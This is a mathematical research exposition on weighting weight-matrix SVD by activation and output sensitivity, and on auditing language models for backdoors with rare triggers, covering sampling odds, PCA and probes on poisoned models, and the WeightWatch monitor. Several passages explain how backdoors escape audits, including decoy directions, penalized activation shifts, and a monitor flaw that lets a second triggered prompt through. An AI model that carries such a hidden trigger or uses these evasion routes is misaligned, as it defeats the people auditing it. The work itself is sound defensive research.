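Suppose a layer multiplies its input activation $a$ by $W$, and we want to replace $W$ with a matrix $\hat W$ of rank $k$. Ordinary SVD minimizes the error in the weights, $\|W - \hat W\|_F^2$. The mean squared error in the layer's outputs is a different quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(W-\hat W)a\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\big[(W-\hat W)\,C\,(W-\hat W)^\top\big] = \big\|(W-\hat W)\,C^{1/2}\big\|_F^2 .$$

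Here $C^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix whose square is $C$. The first step assumes that the activations average to zero, or that the new layer can add a constant to account for their mean. Otherwise $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ replaces $C$.

The matrix $\hat W C^{1/2}$ has rank at most $k$, so it can't come closer to $WC^{1/2}$ than the truncated SVD of $WC^{1/2}$ does. The smallest possible error is therefore the sum of the squared singular values of $WC^{1/2}$ from number $k+1$ on. The following choice achieves it:

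$$\hat W = \big[\,W C^{1/2}\,\big]_k\, C^{-1/2},$$

where $[\cdot]_k$ keeps the $k$ largest singular values. If $C$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse, which is zero on the directions where $C$ is zero, does the same job. González-Martínez (2025), in *BALF*, proves a version of this result that also covers the convolutional layers of image models.

The projection formula $\hat W = U_kU_k^\top W$ gives the same error as the pseudoinverse formula, where the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ output-side singular directions of $WC^{1/2}$. The outputs $Wa$ have covariance $WCW^\top$, so these directions are the principal components of the layer's outputs. The two formulas agree on every input direction in which the sample varies. If the sample never varies along some direction, the pseudoinverse formula gives that direction no response, whereas the projection formula keeps any part of the original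 response that lies in the span of $U_k$. The sample contains no information about which is better.

For the small matrix with singular values 6 and 2, and inputs with standard deviations 0.1 along $v_1$ and 3 along $v_2$, the best rank-one replacement is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its mean squared error on these inputs is 0.36, compared with 36 for the rank-one matrix from ordinary SVD. But it maps the input $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$, whereas the original matrix maps it to $(6,-6)$. In this example the weighting only reorders the singular directions of $W$. Usually it also changes the directions, because the principal directions of the inputs seldom coincide with those of $W$.

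### Weighting errors by their effect on the output

An error in one layer's output matters only if later layers pass it on. Write $D = W - \hat W$, and let $J$ run from this layer's output to the network's output. To first order, the final output changes by $JDa$, with mean square

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a^\top D^\top J^\top J\, D\, a\big].$$

Both $a$ and $J$ depend on the prompt. If $J^\top J$ and $aa^\top$ vary independently of each other across the sample, the average splits:

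$$\mathbb{E}\big[a^\top D^\top J^\top J\, D\, a\big] = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(G D C D^\top\big) = \big\|G^{1/2} D\, C^{1/2}\big\|_F^2 .$$

The argument from the previous subsection then leads to the SVD of $G^{1/2} W C^{1/2}$.

Setting both $C$ and $G$ to the identity gives the ordinary SVD of $W$. Weight-only analysis is therefore the special case in which every input direction is equally strong and every output direction matters equally. This is seldom true of typical inputs, but weight-only analysis does give weight to directions that are absent from a sample of inputs. Setting only $G$ to the identity gives the SVD of $WC^{1/2}$. With both weightings, the singular values don't change when the layer's input or output coordinates are rescaled, a property they share with Hankel singular values. Hamadouche and Hussain decompose $C^{1/2} G\, C^{1/2}$ at each layer, which corresponds to $W$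 being the identity.

The independence assumption can fail badly. Suppose the activation along some direction and the output's sensitivity to that direction are each 10 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. Both mean squares are 1, so the two-sided formula estimates the mean squared effect as 1. The true value is $0.01 \times 10^2 \times 10^2 = 100$ if both are nonzero on the same inputs, and zero if they are never nonzero together. Many language models contain gated layers, which multiply one signal by another and can easily produce such correlations.

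### Compression experiments

Most evidence for these weightings comes from research on compression. González-Martínez replaced the layers of trained image classifiers with low-rank versions, without retraining them. For models trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the second moments of the activations were estimated from 8,192 images. Ordinary SVD lost accuracy even at modest compression. The input-aware version cut the arithmetic of ResNeXt-101, a large image model, by 45% and lost one percentage point of accuracy. Other models were harder to compress, and halving the arithmetic of ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy by almost 14 points. About 1,000 images often worked nearly as well as 8,192 for estimating the second moments.

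Garg, Koguchi and colleagues, in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, use a cruder weighting in which each direction counts fully or not at all. They find a subspace that holds most of the energy of a layer's inputs, do the same for its outputs, and project the weight matrix onto both. In ViT-L/16, an image transformer, the weight matrices averaged 81% of the highest rank their shapes allow before projection and 20% after. After further fine-tuning, a version with a quarter of the parameters was as accurate as the original.

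This share depends on the training and the data. An image transformer trained from scratch on ImageNet used 35% of the available rank, compared with 69% for one that kept its weights from weakly supervised pretraining. Garg and colleagues chose the size of each subspace by searching for the point at which validation accuracy began to fall. This test counts a direction that serves only a stealthy backdoor as unused.

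Hamadouche and Hussain compared the weightings on two small networks without convolutions, one that classifies handwritten digits (MNIST) and one that classifies ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). For each weighting, they kept enough directions in every layer to hold 99.99% of the total, then ran the original network with its activations confined to those directions.

| Ranking | MNIST directions | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 directions | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
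|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1,024 | 96.60% | 4,608 | 54.45% |
| $C$ only | 998 | 96.60% | 4,319 | 54.53% |
| $G$ only | 661 | 96.60% | 2,199 | 54.52% |
| Both | 277 | 96.00% | 1,339 | 53.71% |

The sample inputs excited nearly every direction to some extent, so using covariance alone removed very few directions. Combining it with $G$ removed about 70% of them with a loss of less than one point. Part of this reduction comes from having only ten classes. The last hidden layer feeds ten outputs through one matrix, so $G$ has rank at most ten there, and the combined ranking kept exactly ten directions in that layer of both networks. A language model has many more outputs than activations per layer, so the number of outputs does not limit the rank in this way.

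This experiment's comparison with weight-only analysis is less informative than it looks, because some of the baseline's lost accuracy may come from a single matrix. The baseline used ordinary SVD to cut every weight matrix to half its rank, which reduced accuracy to 85.5% on MNIST and 39.1% on CIFAR-10. The parameter counts that Hamadouche and Hussain report match a baseline that cut even the final matrix from rank ten to rank five, although that matrix has to separate ten classes.

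They also trained new networks with layers only as wide as the combined ranking suggested, and these reached 95.45% and 54.44% accuracy. Because the new networks start from new weights, their accuracy shows how large a network the task needs, not which directions of the original network matter.

### Operating points and state-space layers

In *From Black-Box to White-Box*, Moon (2025) linearizes a network around a single input instead of sampling. Let $B$ be the Jacobian from the network's input to its hidden activations, and $J$ the Jacobian from the hidden activations to the output. Then $BB^\top$ serves as the reachability Gramian and $J^\top J$ as the observability Gramian. In Moon's $J$, only the entries for the last hidden layer are nonzero, so the nonzero Hankel values are the singular values of $JB$, the derivative of the whole network at that input.

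One of Moon's two examples is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and two outputs. Its units use the GELU function, which stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs. At the input $(0.3, -0.2)$, the Hankel values are 0.198 and 0.003, so one direction accounts for nearly all of the local response. At $(-2, -2)$, many units saturate, meaning they stop responding to small changes. The largest Hankel value falls to 0.060, and the leading direction shifts toward the units that still respond. The weights are the same at both inputs, so a ranking based on weights alone could not reflect this change.

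Moon also scores individual neurons by their share in the leading directions, but these scores need caution. In the other example, a network with one input and one output, the leading direction is $B$ scaled to length one, so the scores rank neurons by reachability alone. The top-scoring neuron is in the first layer, and its entry in the observability matrix is zero.

When a layer contains a linear system, as in state-space models (a family of sequence models), balanced truncation applies exactly and its error bound still holds. The Gramians then depend only on the weights, so this is a weight-only analysis. It is better than an SVD of one matrix because it follows signals from the layer's input to its output.

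Chahine and colleagues apply it repeatedly during early training. On CIFAR-10 images presented as sequences, a model reduced from 384 state variables per layer to about 93 reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a model trained at the smaller size from the start and 86.5% for the full-size model. On some other tasks, the number of state variables hardly affected accuracy, and truncation was no better than starting with a small model.

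Hankel values don't necessarily fall off quickly in a trained model. In *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) trained a model to recognize handwritten digits from sequences of pixels, then removed 80% of its state variables by balanced truncation. Accuracy dropped to 11%, about what guessing would give. When they added the sum of the Hankel values to the training loss as a penalty, the truncated model reached 98.9%. The penalty must be applied during training, so it doesn't help with a finished model. The method also works only for systems with fixed matrices, whereas newer designs such as Mamba change the matrices with the input.

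### Large directions and functional directions

Recurrent networks, which apply the same weight matrix at every time step, allow a clean test of whether large singular directions are the ones a network relies on. Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units on two tasks. In one task, a network adds up one of two noisy signals, chosen by a context cue, and reports whether the total is positive or negative. In the other, it produces a sine wave of a requested frequency. The state $x$ of each network follows

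$$\tau\dot x = -x + Wr + \text{inputs and noise}, \qquad r = \tanh(x).$$

The activity was simple, with fewer than ten principal components holding over 95% of its variance, but the weight matrix was not. When Krause and colleagues rebuilt $W$ from its largest singular directions, two example networks needed 88 and 86 of the 100 to recover their original performance, which they defined loosely as an error at most four times that of the full network. Adding more directions didn't always help. In one network, the 61st sent the activity for one of the two answers to the wrong endpoint.

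They then looked for "operative dimensions", the directions whose removal from $W$ most alters the network's next step at states it visits. Removing an output direction $a$ changes the next step by an amount proportional to $|a^\top W r|$, so the most operative direction at a single state is $Wr$. Combining many visited states gives the principal components of $Wr$, which are the output-side singular directions of $WC^{1/2}$, where $C$ here is the uncentered average of $rr^\top$. This method from neuroscience thus solves the same minimization problem as activation-aware compression. Just 15 of these directions were enough for the context task and 29 for the sine waves. The operative directions lined up only weakly with the largest singular directions of $W$.

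The choice of sampled states strongly affected the result. Directions computed from random states performed much worse than those computed from states the networks visit. In the context task, directions found in one context also performed poorly in the other, even though a single matrix handles both. Sampling only the first context would therefore have meant discarding much of what is important to the second. Directions found for one answer worked fairly well for the other.

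Recurrent networks can also depend on low-variance activity, as the simulated jet of Otto and colleagues did. Suppose the output is $w^\top x$, where $w$ is the vector of readout weights and $x$ is the activity. The size of the output is the product of the length of $w$, the length of $x$ and the cosine of the angle between them. If the sizes of the output and the activity are fixed, a longer $w$ means a smaller cosine. Networks with small readout weights therefore tend to produce their output along the largest principal components, which neuroscientists call aligned dynamics. Networks with large readout weights can produce it along directions with little variance, which is called oblique dynamics. PCA of the activity can miss the output direction in an oblique network, but $G$ would assign that direction a large value because $G$ contains the term $ww^\top$.

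Transformers also depend on some directions that ordinary SVD ranks last. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared each weight matrix in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range of singular values expected from a random matrix. Query matrices had many singular values above this range, and some MLP matrices had values above and below it. The input directions of both the large and small outliers matched a principal direction of the activations unusually well. In one BERT matrix the match exceeded 0.5, compared with roughly 0.12 for a random direction in the same space. This measure takes the best match among all principal directions, whatever their variance, so by itself it doesn't establish that typical inputs have large components along the small singular directions.

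A removal test gives more direct evidence. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size, split them into ten equal groups, and set one group at a time to zero. Removing the largest values damaged the model's text predictions most. But in the MLP matrices with outliers at the low end, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle groups. As in the two-by-two example, strong activations along $v_i$ can make up for a small $\sigma_i$.

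Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs when they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, but fell sharply when they removed them afterwards. They infer that fine-tuning works largely through small singular values, and that pruning these could undo a model's alignment, though they didn't test alignment. Another explanation for the accuracy results is that fine-tuning repaired the damage when the removal came first.

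The singular values in this study are those of the full matrix $W$, not the weight difference $\Delta W$. A change that is large within $\Delta W$ can lie along a direction where $W$ has a small singular value. An auditor who searches only the top of a suspect model's own spectrum could therefore miss a backdoor, but the result is not evidence that backdoors sit at the bottom of the spectrum of $\Delta W$.

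### What the transfer loses

$J$ is a local linearization, so, like empirical Gramians, it can miss a threshold that no sampled input crosses. For example, if a unit outputs $5\max(0,\, a - 2)$ and $a$ stays between −1 and 1 on every sampled prompt, the unit's derivative is always zero and it adds nothing to $G$. But an input that raises $a$ to 4 makes the unit output 10. More samples of the same kind or more accurate derivatives would not reveal this behavior.

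Both $C$ and $G$ also depend on the prompt set. Hamadouche and Hussain warn that their ranks may underestimate directions that become important when the inputs change. González-Martínez tested one such change by estimating the activation statistics on normal CIFAR-10 images and measuring accuracy on corrupted versions. The additional accuracy loss was typically under 2.5 points. However, blurred or noisy pictures of the same ten kinds of object still excite many of the same internal directions, and a trigger may not excite those directions.

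The error bound of balanced truncation has no general equivalent for nonlinear networks. González-Martínez proves a bound for a simple chain of layers. It multiplies the error from each layer by the greatest possible gain of every later layer. With ten later layers that can each triple a signal, the factor is 59,049. He says the bound is typically loose in deep networks. Even a tight version would limit only the average error on the sampled inputs. In transformers, attention also moves information between token positions, so an analyst has to decide whether the state is one position's activations or those of the whole prompt.

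Good compression on typical inputs therefore does not prove that a model has no rare behavior. Suppose a trigger activates an input direction along which the sampled prompts never vary. The pseudoinverse formula removes the layer's response to that direction, and perhaps the backdoor with it. The projection formula preserves the response if its output lies among the directions kept. The two compressed layers give identical outputs on every sampled prompt, so testing them on those prompts cannot show which one still has the backdoor.

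## Why a rare trigger is ranked differently by weights and by activations

Any ranking of internal directions depends on which inputs it considers, and for a rare trigger that choice decides the result. A ranking can consider typical inputs, which are the prompts from ordinary use, weighted by frequency. It can instead consider all possible inputs, which include every prompt a user could send, however rare. It can also consider arbitrary vectors, which are activations that a researcher can write down and even insert into a running model but that may not arise from any prompt.

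Input-aware analysis usually reflects typical inputs, because analysts estimate $C$ and $G$ from a sample of them. Weight-only analysis covers arbitrary vectors, including ones no prompt can produce, because $\sigma_i$ is the gain for an input exactly along $v_i$. The auditor cares about any input that a prompt can produce, because anyone who knows the trigger can type it.

### Prompts and arbitrary vectors

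A model accepts only finitely many prompts, and each produces a single point in the space of activations at a given layer and position. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens there are more than $10^{4691}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens, but these still produce only a tiny fraction of the points in that space.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, study what this means for steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. They prove that, for a transformer with smooth activation functions and randomly drawn initial weights, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals an activation from some prompt is zero. The probability stays zero after any finite number of training steps. The result covers both random steering vectors and the usual kind, the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts.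 A specially chosen vector can force a match at one token position, but the match almost surely fails at the next.

The theorem covers only exact matches, which limits its usefulness to auditors. A prompt whose activation came within rounding error of a steered one would presumably produce the same behavior. Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three open models and found none that came close, though they could try only a tiny fraction of the candidates.

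In a linear system, the reachable states form a subspace, so a direction is either reachable or not. A language model's activations usually have at least a small component along every direction, so a more useful measure of reachability is the largest component that any possible prompt can produce.

### A three-direction example

Let $a(x)$ be the activation that prompt $x$ sends into a matrix, and call $|v_i^\top a(x)|$ the strength with which $x$ excites direction $i$. The three input sets then lead to three scores:

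$$\text{weight-only: } \sigma_i, \qquad \text{typical-input: } \sigma_i\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^\top a)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{worst-prompt: } \sigma_i \max_x |v_i^\top a(x)|.$$

Suppose a weight difference has three input directions with gains 5, 3 and 2. No prompt excites the first direction. Only a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million excites the second, with strength 10. Everyday text excites the third with a root-mean-square strength of 1 and a maximum of 4.

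| Direction | Excited by | Weight-only score | Typical-input score | Worst-prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no prompt | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | the trigger | 3 | 0.03 | 30 |
| 3 | everyday text | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Direction 2's score of 0.03 is an average over typical inputs. Its mean squared strength is $10^{-6} \times 10^2 = 10^{-4}$, the square root of that is 0.01, and multiplying by the gain of 3 gives 0.03. The backdoor accounts for about 0.02% of the energy that the fine-tune adds on typical inputs, so an analyst who keeps 99.9% of the energy discards it. The trigger would have to occur in one of every 225 prompts for direction 2 to score as high as direction 3 on typical inputs.

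The weight-only ranking does better here because an auditor who reads the top two directions sees the backdoor. But if the gain of direction 2 were 1, weight-only analysis would rank it last, even though its worst-prompt score of 10 would still be the highest.

There is a reason to expect a substantial gain for a trigger that users almost never type. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that gradient training changes a matrix by a sum of outer products,

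$$\Delta W \approx \sum_p g_p h_p^\top,$$

where $p$ runs over the token positions in the training data, $h_p$ is the activation that entered the matrix, and $g_p$ is the error signal, with the learning rate and sign included. The weight difference therefore reflects how often the trigger occurred in training and how much it mattered to the loss there. Its frequency in later use has no effect on the weights. In one of their backdoored models half of the training examples contained the trigger, and in another 20% did. Activations on typical inputs reflect the frequency in use, which may be one in a million.

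The formula doesn't guarantee that the trigger's direction ranks first. Ordinary examples contribute to the same sum, and the error signal from triggered examples shrinks once the model has learned the backdoor.

All three scores leave out what later layers do with the change. Weighting by effect on the output includes this, but the result depends on how the effects are averaged. A construction in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) has two directions that affect the output equally strongly in any one context, but the second direction's effect flips sign between contexts. When the derivatives are averaged, the second direction cancels out and only the first remains, which can hold an arbitrarily small share of the activation variance. Averaging $J^\top J$, as in $G$, avoids the cancellation.

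### How often a sample contains the trigger

If a trigger occurs in a fraction $p$ of prompts, a random sample of $n$ prompts contains it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}.$$

A sample of a million prompts has about a 63% chance of including the trigger if it appears in one prompt in a million, and about a 1% chance if it appears in one in a hundred million. A 95% chance requires roughly $3/p$ prompts, where $p$ is the trigger's frequency, which is 3 million in the first case and 300 million in the second. An auditor who finds no trigger in a million prompts can rule out only frequencies above about three in a million, at 95% confidence, and only if they would have recognized a triggered prompt.

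Even when the inputs include the trigger, averaging can hide its effect. One triggered prompt among a million gives direction 2 a typical-input score of 0.03, which is too low to notice. If the analyst records the largest strength instead of the average, the same prompt gives direction 2 a score of 30, compared with 8 for direction 3. Zhong and Raghunathan also recorded extremes when they audited released models. They ran a million transcripts and, for each weight direction, kept those whose activations had the highest and lowest cosine similarity with it. They acknowledge that this method cannot find a backdoor if no transcript contains the trigger. An auditor who wants to interpret a weight direction by reading transcripts therefore still needs a triggered input.

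*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a trigger appears in one in a hundred million prompts, a test set of a thousand prompts has a 0.001% chance of containing it, but a service that handles a billion prompts a day would receive it about ten times daily.

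Jones and colleagues try to address this gap by extrapolation. They estimate the probability that the model's answer to each test query shows the unwanted behavior, then fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to the larger number of queries expected in use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method works when risk rises gradually from query to query. But with a well-hidden backdoor, the probability may be near zero on every prompt without the trigger and near one on every prompt with it, giving almost no warning.

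*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two other substitutes for random sampling. Random sampling can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$ because it almost always returns zero for both. One method searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the search's bias toward those inputs. The other extrapolates from activations on random inputs. The paper tests both on transformers with one to four layers, estimating output probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ from only 65,536 runs of the model. Both methods beat random sampling, and searching usually beat extrapolating.

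One of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This can reveal a rare combination of common parts. It can't reveal direction 2 if no sample contains the trigger, because every sampled activation, and therefore every recombination, has a component of zero along that direction. A search can in principle find the trigger, but Wu and Hilton note that it fails when inputs that produce the output are too hard to find. A four-token trigger that has no effect until all four tokens are present is hard to find this way, because partial matches provide very little guidance.

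*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding one failure is a different task from estimating its probability. For backdoors, the probability can also mislead, because an estimate of one in a hundred million may be accurate for ordinary users, but an attacker who planted the trigger can send it every time.

### Principal components and probes on a poisoned model

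In Zhong and Raghunathan's PCA experiment, the first two components isolated the triggered prompts when the sample contained 313 of them, but not when it contained ten. Other researchers had poisoned the model during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage in which people's ratings shape the model's answers. Zhong and Raghunathan took 313 harmful prompts and had GPT-4.1 write a harmless prompt of similar form for each. For every prompt, they recorded the residual stream after each layer at the point where the model begins its answer, and joined these vectors into one.

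They then ran PCA on these 626 prompts plus either 313 or ten harmful prompts with the trigger added. The covariance of a mixture explains why ten were too few. If a fraction $p$ of the sample is triggered, and $\delta$ is the difference between the average triggered activation and the average of the others, then

$$C = (1-p)\,C_0 + p\,C_1 + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top,$$

where $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the covariances within the two groups. The last term contains the separation that PCA needs. Its factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.22 when 313 of 939 prompts are triggered and 0.015 when 10 of 636 are, so the separation contributes about 14 times less variance. At one prompt in a million it contributes about 220,000 times less than in the first case. Even the sample with ten triggered prompts was therefore much more favorable than anything an auditor could expect from ordinary traffic.

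The trigger may still have dominated a later component, since Zhong and Raghunathan show only the first two. But without labels, an auditor couldn't tell which one.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences, which require no triggered examples. The difference between the model's activations on the two sentences defines a direction, and the probe measures how closely other activations align with it. In one pair, the first sentence asked for cheerful, inspiring words and the second for ugly curse words. In the other pair, the first asked the model to say something it usually says and the second something it usually doesn't. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts but did not cleanly separate triggered from untriggered ones, which is unsurprising because neither pair has much to do with the trigger. They note that such probes require a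 hypothesis about the behavior, which an auditor may not have.

One singular direction of the weight difference did separate the triggered prompts cleanly. It had only the twelfth-highest gain in the attention output matrix of the fourth layer (counting from zero), so reading only the top direction would have missed it. Zhong and Raghunathan could single it out because they had triggered prompts to test it on. The case study shows that the weights contained a usable direction. Their full monitor, which watches many such directions at once, is a fairer test of whether someone without triggered prompts can use it.

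Not every activation method needs triggered examples in advance. A simple baseline in the same paper measures, for each prompt, how far the suspect model's activations are from the base model's. At a false positive rate of 2%, it caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts on two models poisoned in the same way, but only 12%, 52% and 20% on three others. Because the baseline scores prompts one at a time, a rare trigger isn't averaged away, but it can't be flagged until someone sends it.

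### Rare concepts in AxBench

Zhong and Raghunathan also cite *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how well directions in activation space detect 500 concepts in text. It compares F1 scores on a test set in which half the examples contain the concept with scores on one in which about 1% do. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that contain the concept) and recall (the share of examples with the concept that are flagged). From the first set to the second, the score of sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, fell from 0.702 to 0.239. The score of PCA fell from 0.695 to 0.038.

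These drops are at most indirect evidence that activation methods fail on rare behavior, because Wu and colleagues changed only the test set, adding 3,600 examples without the concept. The directions stayed the same, and the PCA direction came from examples that all contained the concept. The experiment therefore didn't test whether PCA or a sparse autoencoder can discover a direction that is rare in the data it is trained on.

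Much of the drop also comes from the F1 score itself. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and a precision equal to the concept's frequency. It scores 0.67 on the balanced set and 0.02 on the other, and PCA did hardly better on either. The probability that a method scores a random example with the concept above a random one without it doesn't depend on the concept's frequency. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure, while PCA averaged 0.65, sparse autoencoders 0.70, and the difference in means between labeled examples, which had 72 examples of each concept to learn from, 0.94. The benchmark is evidence that labeled examples help a great deal and that a mediocre detector becomes nearly useless when its target is rare. The poisoned model is better evidence that PCA overlooks a rare direction, although it is only one model.

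### Side effects on ordinary text

The example may oversimplify the backdoor. Fine-tuning on narrow data may also shift activations on unrelated text, in which case an auditor could find the behavior without the trigger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports such shifts in models trained on false facts, bad advice and similar narrow material.

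Suppose we change the example so that every prompt excites direction 2 with strength 0.1, always with the same sign. Its typical-input score rises from 0.03 to 0.30, still well below the 2 of direction 3. But if the auditor averages the signed changes over 10,000 texts, and direction 3 is positive as often as negative, direction 3's contribution shrinks to around $2/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.02$. The shift along direction 2 is constant, so it stays at 0.30 and now stands out. The triggered prompts would add only 0.00003 to this average, so the auditor is detecting a side effect of the backdoor training, not the effect of the trigger.

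A backdoor doesn't need to have this side effect. Minder and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting: when all the training examples share a theme, a model can lower its loss by representing that theme everywhere. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the shift, and broad fine-tuning like that used for chat models produced little or no shift. An attacker can also penalize the shift during training, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did. Averaging over ordinary text is still worthwhile because it takes little compute and sometimes reveals the behavior directly, but finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behavior.

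### Missed directions and false alarms

In the example, input-aware analysis misses direction 2 and weight-only analysis flags direction 1. A direction that no prompt excites can get a large gain in several ways, even though the sum of outer products contains only activations that occurred in training. LoRA usually starts from a random matrix $A$, and the input directions of $\Delta W = sBA$ can keep some of that randomness. Activations also drift as earlier layers change, so a direction that was active early in training may be idle at the end. An attacker can also add a large component along an idle direction as a decoy, without affecting the model's behavior.

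Weights can even change a great deal along active directions without changing what the model computes. Petrowitsch and colleagues give the example of reordering the hidden units of an MLP. Let $\Pi$ be the matrix that reorders them. The hidden activation $a$ becomes $\Pi a$ and the writer matrix $W$ becomes $W\Pi^\top$, so the output is still $W\Pi^\top\Pi a = Wa$. But the weight difference applied to the new activation gives

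$$\Delta W\,\Pi a = Wa - W\Pi a,$$

which can be very large. The change in the activations contributes $W\Pi a - Wa$ to the output and cancels it exactly. An auditor who reads $\Delta W$ alone sees a major change to a model that behaves exactly as before.

A method may also detect a backdoor correctly but identify the wrong weights. Khilar reset every weight used in a successful trigger search to its base-model value, and the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The backdoor therefore did not rely on those weights, or at least not only on them.

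Combining the two rankings doesn't automatically remove either error. If the sample contains no triggered prompt, directions 1 and 2 both have a typical-input score of exactly zero. This happens in 37% of million-prompt samples even when the trigger's frequency is one in a million. Discarding every direction with a score of zero removes both the false alarm and the backdoor, while keeping them all leaves the auditor with the weight-only ranking.

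An auditor needs information about possible inputs to tell these two directions apart. Any prompt that excites a direction gives a lower bound on its worst-prompt score, so a successful search can show that the score is high, but a failed search gives no upper bound. The easiest upper bound is the gain times the greatest length an activation can have. If that length is 12, the bounds for the three directions are 60, 36 and 24, which is the same order as the weight-only ranking. A more useful bound must account for which activations the model's tokens can produce.

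## Using the top directions of a weight difference

Ranking the directions of $\Delta W$ by singular value may put the trigger's direction near the top, but it doesn't show which direction that is. Two methods use the top directions without needing to identify the trigger's. WeightWatch, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, tracks activations along all the top directions while the model is in use and flags any input that produces an unusual activation along one of them. In rank truncation, an auditor keeps only the strongest direction of each $\Delta W$ and then questions the resulting model. Both methods require the base model's weights and involve running the suspect model.

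### How WeightWatch works

For each of the two writer matrices in a layer, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's, compute the SVD of the difference, and keep the 20 output-side singular directions with the largest gains, which makes 40 per layer. They leave out the last three layers for numerical stability. All their backdoored models descend from Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, so the monitor tracks $29 \times 40 = 1{,}160$ directions. This step uses no inputs and doesn't translate the directions into tokens, as Petrowitsch and colleagues later did.

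The second step takes place while the model runs. Let $u$ be one of the directions, scaled to length one, and let $a_t$ be the residual stream after that layer at token $t$. The monitor computes the cosine similarity

$$\cos(a_t, u) = \frac{u^\top a_t}{\|a_t\|}$$

for every token, and notes the smallest and largest values in the input, $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$. It compares them with the smallest and largest values in all earlier inputs, $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$. If, for any direction,

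$$s_{\min} < c_{\min} - 0.01 \quad\text{or}\quad s_{\max} > c_{\max} + 0.01,$$

it flags the input. The 0.01 allows for rounding. Each direction has one normal range for the user's text and another for the model's answer, because the model reacts differently to the two.

The singular value only determines whether a direction is selected. All selected directions then count equally, so a backdoor in the twelfth direction is as easy to catch as one in the first. The monitor tracks the output direction $u$, not the input pattern $v$, so it detects anything that moves the residual stream along $u$, even if the movement didn't come from the altered matrix.

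WeightWatch gets its directions from the weights, but it can reveal a backdoor only when someone sends an input containing the trigger. It can therefore protect a service that is already running, but a lack of alerts doesn't show that a model is safe to release.

The monitor also needs ordinary text to set its normal ranges. For the backdoor tests, Zhong and Raghunathan simulated user traffic with 50,000 conversations, two thirds from WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot) and one third from UltraChat (synthetic conversations). They used 90% of the conversations to set the ranges and the rest to measure false positives.

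In monitoring mode, the published algorithm widens the range after each flag to include the new value. As written, it can therefore block the first triggered prompt and let a similar second one through. An operator could avoid this by widening a range only after someone has checked the flagged input. The detection rates below are for triggers that are new to the monitor.

### The bound on false positives

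Suppose $n-1$ ordinary inputs have set the range for one direction, and another ordinary input arrives from the same distribution. Each of the $n$ inputs is equally likely to have the highest similarity, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability $1/n$. It falls below the old minimum with the same probability. For $t$ directions, adding up these probabilities gives

$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}.$$

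With 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 5%, or 10% if we count the separate ranges for user and model text. Zhong and Raghunathan measured much lower average rates, between 0.2% and 0.7%. One unusual conversation can fall outside many ranges at once, and the bound counts it once for each. In a run of a million conversations on Llama 3.1 8B, the flag rate fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$, as the bound predicts.

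The argument depends on future traffic resembling past traffic. A service that opens in a new country could get a burst of false alarms. The bound also does not guarantee detection, since a trigger whose effect stays inside the normal ranges raises no alarm.

### Results on backdoored models

All the backdoored models in these tests refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains the trigger. Five are LoRA fine-tunes published by other researchers, and five are published models whose human-feedback training was poisoned. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the full fine-tunes themselves. The table gives the share of triggered prompts the monitor flagged before the model began to answer, and the share it had flagged by the end.

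| Training | Trigger | Models | Flagged before answer | Flagged by end of answer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one string | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | three strings together | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | any one of three strings | 1 | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
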